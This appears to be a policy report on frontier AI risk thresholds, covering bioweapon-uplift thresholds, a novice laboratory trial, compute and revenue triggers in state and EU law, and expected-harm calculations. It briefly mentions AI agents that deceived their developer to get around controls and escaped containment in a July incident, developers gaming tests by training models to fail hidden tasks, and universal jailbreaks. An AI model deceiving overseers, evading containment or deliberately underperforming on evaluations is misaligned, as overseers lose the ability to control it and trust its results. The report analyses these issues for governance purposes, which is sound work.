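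Under such a rule, a developer has to argue that a model is safe even if the model hasn't crossed a threshold. Capability tests still matter, because a less capable model needs a much shorter argument. But the argument must also cover the model's behavior and its containment, both of which went wrong in July. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, and its own reviewers still decide whether each one is good enough. Mint's account of September suggests that an outside reviewer would first ask about the two and a half hours between the alarm and the end of the run.

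## Thresholds for help with biological weapons

Testers can't measure help with biological weapons as directly as hacking skill, so developers have to judge the danger from substitute measures, some of which differ greatly from actual weapons work. Developers still agree more closely on a threshold for biological weapons than on thresholds in most other fields. Biological risk was also the first risk for which Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened a model's safeguards without claiming that the model had reached the threshold.

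### Novices, experts and new pathogens

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of six large developers and finds that their thresholds are slight variations on one idea. A model reaches the threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

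Developers focus on non-experts because there are so many of them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that the few people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the training to do it with biological weapons, and that a capable model might supply the expertise they lack. Help to experts is a separate worry, since fewer people could use it but they might produce something worse than any known pathogen.

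| Developer | Help to non-experts | Help to experts, or novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help that enables anyone with a basic relevant technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle itself with connected equipment |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon |
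| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate threshold |

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company confirmed that the framework containing it was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the team in CB-2 has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that the specialist it lacks is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

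Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" don't specify how many novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold could require enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If a million novices tried, that would be the difference between a hundred successes and a million.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google decides whether a model has reached the threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. This baseline is fixed, so it avoids the risk creep described earlier. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. One careless competitor could therefore justify lower standards at Google without any change to the threshold. In April 2026, Google also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that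 would do significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new level but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

These policies also barely cover specialised biological models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such models can be quite small, so the ability to design something new may appear first outside the companies that have a threshold for it.

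### What each kind of test leaves unproved

Developers combine several kinds of evidence, from cheap quizzes to experiments with real equipment.

| Evidence | What a good result shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows the relevant facts | That it can use them when an experiment fails |
| Troubleshooting questions | The model can find the fault in an experiment that an expert describes | That a novice could describe the fault, or fix it |
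| Expert red-teaming | A specialist can draw dangerous advice out of the model | That a novice would know what to ask, or that the advice adds much to an internet search |
| Uplift trials on paper | Novices give better answers or write better plans with the model than without it | That they could carry out the plans by hand |
| Uplift trials in a laboratory | Novices complete more of the practical work | That they could obtain the materials, join the steps together and escape detection |

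Models now outscore specialists on troubleshooting questions. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. The test has 322 questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the parts they took, while novices with AI help scored 28 percent and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices' result comes from a written trial by Scale AI. The models tested alone may have been newer than those the novices used, which could explain part of the gap. Still, novices using a model probably perform much worse than the model would alone.

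Red-teaming produces the most alarming evidence, which is also the hardest to interpret. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which the Stanford microbiologist David Relman described a chatbot that produced parts of an attack plan without being asked. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. This partly answers the objection that novices wouldn't know what to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. Transcripts can't settle the dispute because they don't show what the same person would have achieved without the chatbot.

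The Forum advises developers to judge all the evidence together, but concedes that nobody knows which combination is enough to show that a model has reached the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that someone might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called the safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

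Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time let the company keep a model on the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model therefore needed ASL-3 safeguards even if it was unclear whether it had crossed a threshold. In practice, ASL-3 meant classifiers (separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers), rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

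OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and completes multi-step tasks on a computer. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the company as saying it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

The test results were mixed. On one set of ten hard biology questions, the agent got four right, against 1.5 for o3. This is very little evidence, since the true success rate could be anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent. On a test about acquiring pathogens, the agent avoided an error that had usually made earlier models fail, and on other benchmarks it did about as well as o3. The experts OpenAI consulted saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for people who already had laboratory experience. OpenAI's threshold is about novices,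 so the clearest warning concerned a somewhat different group.

Both companies had reversed the usual burden of proof by adopting safety measures because they couldn't show that their models lacked the dangerous ability. They had little choice once the models passed the easy tests, since they could no longer use failure on those tests to rule the ability out.

Better evidence would also have taken a long time to arrive. The best available study of novices in a laboratory began in late June 2025, after the release of Opus 4, and was still running when ChatGPT agent came out. Its results appeared in February 2026. Companies have good reason to act first, even on evidence as weak as ten quiz questions, because they can relax a filter that turns out to be unnecessary but can't recall stolen weights or advice that somebody has already followed.

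### Costs and complaints

Precautions against biological weapons mostly burden people with no bad intentions. OpenAI subjected all biology prompts to a higher tier of scrutiny. Suppose, for illustration, that one biology user in a million is dangerous and that a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. It would then block about 10,000 innocent users for every dangerous one it screened. Some of them would be working on vaccines or cancer drugs, and SFist reports that some scientists fear tighter restrictions will delay medical research. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters, which helps established laboratories more than students.

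The label also becomes less informative when a developer applies the High safeguards to every model it can't show is below the threshold, because a model that barely worried its testers gets the same designation as one that clearly helps novices.

Obsolete's complaint is that Anthropic did not fully keep a 2023 commitment. Anthropic had said that before it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. When Opus 4 came out, the policy contained broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a defined process for changing it. That is true, but the tests would have been useful, because Anthropic announced with the release of Opus 4 that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

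Earlier the same month, according to Anthropic's version history, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working under the influence of a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and defending against such people is very hard. Still, a threshold means less if a company can adjust the required safeguards shortly before they apply to a model.

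Other critics doubt that the safeguards work. One expert quoted by SFist compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence", and Relman thought the changes made after his own test were insufficient. Outside testing can help developers fix some of the weaknesses. Before the release of ChatGPT agent, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which worked across many kinds of request, and OpenAI fixed all of them. Seven is a lot for a system that was nearly ready for the public, though it is encouraging that the institute found them in time.

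Some developers take no such precautions. A week before OpenAI's announcement, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety information, and testers found that it would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents. Other companies publish the weights of powerful models, and no filter is secure once the weights are public. If a dangerous user can switch to another model, one company's precautions mostly just delay that user.

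Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the alarm is premature because a lack of instructions was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory biology is learned by apprenticeship, like plumbing or surgery. A student may need more than 50 attempts just to move small volumes of liquid accurately. If most would-be attackers are held back mainly by a lack of such skill, a model that only writes text removes the smaller obstacle. Researchers can test this claim without making anything dangerous.

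### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, and 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help rather than how well the companies restricted them.

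Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modeled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The first task tested accurate liquid handling. The next three were the core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, and the last was measuring RNA. Participants received no protocols and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

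Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task when the researchers counted everyone who had started.

The other results look better for the models. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. AI users who succeeded also tended to do so about six days sooner on the study's measure. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

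The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. For a typical task, it estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is about 86 percent. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

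The trial shows no sign that gains on individual tasks compound over a long project. Three independent gains of 1.4 would nearly triple the chance of completing a sequence, but the same statistical model puts the gain for the core sequence at 1.32, and in the raw count, slightly fewer people completed it with AI help.

The main result is fragile because so few people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the team that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could change it. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

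Doing better would take a much larger trial. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, and about 1,600 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise by a factor of 1.4.

### Benchmark scores and risk

Novices with AI scored above leading virologists on the troubleshooting test, but in the laboratory, novices with AI did about as well on the core sequence as novices with a search engine. Anyone using the test score to measure danger would have expected AI to help much more. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters also expected a larger effect, predicting that 12 percent of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27 percent with it.

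The forecasters were clearly too optimistic about novices, but it is less clear whether they overestimated the help from AI. Their forecast implies a ratio of 2.25, which falls within the trial's 95 percent interval for the core sequence, 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out the gain they expected, and it doesn't show that AI gave no help.

The trial also can't show that Anthropic was wrong to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4. When Anthropic set the threshold in force at the time, it imagined an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Participants in the trial had 156 hours, about a month of full-time work. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or connect the tasks into one project. Since no developer has said how much uplift counts as "significant", even a precise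 estimate of 1.4 wouldn't show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the AI group didn't do better. If Olvera is right that the obstacle was manual skill, better text won't help much. Participants' opinions give her some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because it shows how a procedure looks. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task specialists had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill.

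The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA assembly task, they frequently generated incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Homeland Security Newswire reports that SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and similarly concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

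This makes the trial less reassuring about today's models. Developers have been steadily reducing wrong answers, and novices will probably also get better at using the tools. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

### From "cannot rule out" to "likely crossed"

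Anthropic's language has since become firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessments, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it tested in early 2026, and adds that the model's advice can save even experts substantial time. The ASL-3 protections began as provisional, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now commits to at least this level of protection for its biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in the same version of the policy, so biology is one of the few areas where it still has an unconditional if-then commitment.

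Anthropic's models have probably passed CB-1, so the company now has to watch CB-2. It rewrote that threshold in May 2026 and described the change as a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a note on the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the old wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist from design to deployment.

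The new definition is easier to apply, since testers can ask whether a team with the model still needs the specialist. It also looks narrower. A model that made a competent team twice as fast might well have met the old wording, but it wouldn't meet the new one if the team still had to recruit the specialist. The narrower wording matters less because crossing CB-2 would not oblige Anthropic to withhold a model. The company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to share with policymakers its findings about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

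Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the firmer conclusions still rest on quizzes, expert judgement and exercises on paper. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could run one. The Hindustan Times reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one of its two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Up to two-thirds of the money would come from companies whose models such a trial would test, so the lab should register its trials in advance and publish the results whatever they are. It would also have to be quicker than Hong and colleagues, who published 180 days after their last session. By then the companies had replaced the models their participants had used.

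## Training compute and revenue as triggers in law

A law that regulated models by how much they help novices would have to wait for trials as slow as the one by Hong and colleagues. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by using training compute, rather than measured capability, to decide which models the main frontier AI laws cover. The American state laws then impose most duties only on companies with high revenue.

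### Why legislators chose compute and revenue

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For language models, a standard approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations, so its developer knows in advance that it will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 and stay below the American one of 10^26. Later reinforcement learning adds to the total and is harder to predict. Revenue is easier to measure than compute, because accountants already calculate it.

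A capability score, by contrast, can't exist until there is a model to test, and it depends on who ran the test and how hard they tried. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that regulations more commonly use compute, revenue and spending as thresholds because these imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for the companies they cover.

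California's legislature wrote similar preferences into Senate Bill 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It should favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first two criteria well and the third less well, because developers often don't publish how much they used.

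### The triggers and what is in force

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10^26 | Report to the federal government | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a frontier safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
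| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The European rule resembles a capability threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators may assess with benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities, but its provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

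The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and benchmarks. So a small but very capable model can come under the rules, but only if the Commission or the panel notices it.

The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. They became enforceable in August. The official text of 27 July still contained the 10^25 threshold.

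The three state laws share most of their wording. All of them use the 10^26 threshold from the revoked federal order, which is ten times the European threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). They count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward this threshold, as well as compute used for the original training run. A company that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information about it and report critical incidents. The company must also have a frontier safety framework if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

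These laws use compute and revenue to determine which developers must set capability thresholds, but none of them defines a dangerous level of biological or cyber skill. Each of those developers must choose its own thresholds, describe how it tests for them and comply with what it wrote. This gives voluntary policies some legal weight. Under California's law, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

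Each state law also has a narrow incident trigger. As far as anyone has reported, the July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that would make it a catastrophe under these laws. It would probably count as a critical incident only if it met three conditions, each open to legal dispute: the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, they had done so outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

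### What the states dropped, and what Illinois added

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53's sponsors narrowed the bill in response to opposition. They removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The yearly review can therefore only produce advice, and the legislature would have to change any threshold.

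New York's original act applied its main duties to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered some smaller models with capabilities similar to those of a larger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contain neither spending test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company in the top tier, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

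Illinois brought back the audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require them. The version that passed the state senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see unredacted documents. Under that version, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

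The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. A company with very high capability thresholds could pass by testing against them carefully and publishing the results. The auditor would still catch a company that skipped its own tests.

### How compute drifts away from ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If training efficiency improved threefold every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. It would fall below the American threshold almost immediately and below the European one after about two years and one month. If efficiency only doubled each year, falling below the European threshold would take about three years and four months.

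Developers are spending more on training, so more models cross a fixed threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed a compute threshold by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold.

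These two trends suggest opposite corrections. To cover only the most advanced models, legislators would need to raise the threshold as training runs grow. To catch a fixed dangerous ability, such as coaching a novice through making a pathogen, they would need to lower it, because reaching that ability takes less compute every year. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that tracked a fixed ability would have to fall by two-thirds annually and would soon cover many small developers. A single threshold can't achieve both aims, and it isn't clear from the laws which one takes priority. SB 53's findings mention protecting smaller companies from the burden, but also acknowledge that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

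Even within one company, a more capable model can use less training compute than a less capable one. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had got more from reinforcement learning on top of the initial training. GPT-5 may well have exceeded the legal thresholds anyway. But the state laws require a transparency report only for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that trained its most capable model efficiently enough could release it without having to publish one.

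The laws also don't count compute used to run a model. A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts, and Brundage and colleagues note that this "test-time compute" has become relatively more important. It can improve a system's results after training without adding to the legal total. So can running many copies at once, as OpenAI did in its July test.

A fixed threshold may also change developers' behaviour. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies affected by export controls already have strong reasons to economise on compute, and that larger developers may do so to avoid scrutiny. The effect on the largest companies is probably small, since publishing another report is a much smaller burden than falling behind a competitor. The effect could be stronger if the threshold ever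 triggered a mandatory delay.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, asks in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. Nobody has found such an amount, but compute thresholds can still be useful if lawmakers use them only to choose which models to test.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, proposes that developers test every model above a certain amount of compute for dangerous capabilities, and that regulators restrict only the models that the tests show to be dangerous. If one generation of models shows no danger, the threshold can rise before the next. The essay was partly a reply to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation. A year later he signed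 SB 53, which uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

The strongest part of the argument for compute thresholds concerns cost. Without a filter, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests, including the many whose models are obviously too weak to be dangerous. A company that can afford a large training run can usually afford the tests too. Alternatives such as the number of users are less closely related to a model's capabilities, and regulators can often measure them only after release.

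The essay also argues that developers are unlikely to hide their training runs, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is plausible for the original training run but less reassuring for borderline cases, where a company might honestly disagree with a regulator about how to count compute spent on generating training data or on experiments.

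A compute filter works best for dangers that appear first in the largest general models, and poorly for small models trained on specialised data, such as the genome models that researchers have used to design viruses. The revoked US order addressed this with a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be a sufficient trigger, with some based on general capabilities and others on specific risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a tiered system of access to AI in which compute would set only a minimum tier. Evidence of dangerous capabilities could then move a model to a higher tier, but low compute could never move it down.

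The state laws adopt only the first half of the essay's proposal. They use compute as a filter to select developers, but let each developer decide which tests to run and what result should stop a release.

### Thresholds on the company

Several of the dangers in 2026 came from how companies worked rather than from any single model. OpenAI's July incident involved an insecure test environment and gaps in monitoring, and Anthropic's research threshold concerns the combined effect of many models on the company's progress. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, internal use of AI and safety decisions. A company-wide rule would also cover an efficiently trained model, so the company couldn't avoid its duties by keeping one training run below 10^26 operations.

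The state laws require a large developer to assess the risks of using its models internally and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. But these duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the company's revenue doesn't bring its other models under the law.

Revenue is also a weak sign of danger. It mostly measures whether a company can afford to comply, which is a fair reason to use it. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product has no revenue, so it would avoid the framework requirement in all three states, and the audit in Illinois, even if it trained the world's most capable model. New York's original test of $100 million in compute spending would have covered it. Aligning New York's law with California's made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states but created this gap.

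The revenue test also lags, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028. At the current pace, it could release several models in those nine months. A better test would cover any company whose revenue or recent spending on compute exceeded a set amount.

### What a capability trigger would need

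No rule in the table names a test and a score that triggers duties. Article 51 comes closest, since it requires the Commission to supplement the article's benchmarks and indicators when technological progress makes this necessary. In February 2026, however, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. American legislators have tried vaguer wording. Some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, extended testing to models with capabilities similar to models above the compute threshold. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge", and neither that clause nor a comparable one in New York survived.

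A workable law based on capability would first need a fixed test. Legislators would have to specify, or direct an agency to specify, the tasks, the tools and computing budget available to the model, the number of attempts and how to score cheating. Without a rule on cheating, a court could face the scoring problem that METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Legislators would also have to specify what happens when the confidence interval includes the threshold. Even with a perfect test, a developer could not know its duties before training, so the law would probably still have to use compute to determine which developers must test their models.

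Someone other than the developer would need to run the test. Illinois's rules on conflicts of interest are a reasonable start, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can lead to rubber-stamping, and suggest studying alternatives such as payment by insurers or from an industry levy. They estimate that organisations that specialise in outside safety tests of frontier AI employ only a few hundred people full-time. With so few testers, a legal deadline would need the same default as METR's template, with the duties applying until the test is finished.

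Benchmarks also become outdated much faster than laws change. METR's enlarged task suite was close to saturation after about a month, while the EU's single compute figure remained unchanged for years. A statute could give each benchmark an expiry date and require the agency to run the old and new tests on the same models, so that it can convert the threshold to the new test's scale. Until a replacement is ready, models that exceed the old test's range should count as above the threshold. Otherwise, the most capable models would escape regulation because the old test could not measure them.

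The last requirement is protection against gaming. Since a developer would gain from a low score, the independent tester should do the elicitation itself. It should also keep some tasks secret, which makes it harder to train a model to recognise and fail them. This secrecy raises a fairness problem, because a developer can't easily challenge a score on questions it has never seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusion. A second expert team could review disputed tasks in confidence.

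The tester must also be sure that customers get the model it tested. After release, developers often change a model's training, its tools or the amount of reasoning it does, and even a small update could take it over the threshold. Brundage and colleagues describe an early tool called stampr-AI that checks a model's public interface for changes in the model's "fingerprint". A regulator could use such a check to decide when to order a new test, although it wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

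## Setting thresholds by expected harm

Even if a law fixed the test and required an independent tester, lawmakers would still need a reason to set the threshold at one score instead of another. The main proposal is to decide how much harm is tolerable, then set the capability threshold where expected harm would exceed that limit.

### Why risk should inform the threshold without replacing it

In most industries that use risk thresholds, a company estimates the risk of each decision, compares it with the threshold and adds safeguards until the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues recommend a less direct method for AI, in which the company estimates risk when it chooses a capability threshold and then mainly tests whether its models have that capability. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which general requirements power plants must meet.

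Expected harm gives different risks a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, so a company can set its cyber and biological thresholds at the same level of risk. With thresholds written only in terms of capability, it might accept a hundred times more risk in one field than in the other without anyone noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at a new model's results and decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

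The capability threshold stays because risk estimates are so unreliable. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy to do. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, which makes it harder to push the overall estimate down.

They also advise against any strict rule based on risk estimates, even for choosing the capability threshold. A company could keep a threshold that looks too high by its own estimate if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability is very beneficial. That is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but it leaves the judgement to the company that wants to release the model. Another of their suggestions seems safer. A company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to run further tests, or inform a regulator that could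 veto the release.

### One capability, two risks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, tries to put numbers on this approach. For each kind of attack, the formula is:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage per success. The added harm from AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack. The paper then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's online service, more than 1 if anyone can download the weights, and less than 1 if the developer restricts access.

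Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some fraud, and each success costs the victim $1 million. A model raises their success rate from 5 to 10 percent. Under open access, expected harm rises from $50 million to $100 million a year, so the model adds $50 million. If the developer restricts access enough to cut exposure to a fifth, the model adds $10 million, so it poses less risk even though its capability is the same.

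The same calculation in reverse gives a capability threshold. If society tolerates $20 million a year of added harm from this fraud, the developer can offer open access only if the model raises the success rate to no more than 7 percent. Under restricted access, the threshold is 15 percent. A single threshold would be too lax for open access or too strict for restricted access.

AI can also make attacks cheaper and therefore more common. If the model doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, expected harm under open access would be $200 million, and the added harm would be $150 million instead of $50 million.

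### The cyber estimate

For cybercrime, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a baseline of about $500 billion a year. This comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures for global security spending. Their total includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Reported losses would give a far smaller baseline, since losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totalled $16.6 billion.

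The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, which makes $80 billion. It then assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview leads to 20 percent more attempts and that 12 percent of the extra attempts succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added damage is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model.

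| Release of a model at the level of Mythos Preview | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Range, for baselines of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access through the company's service | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
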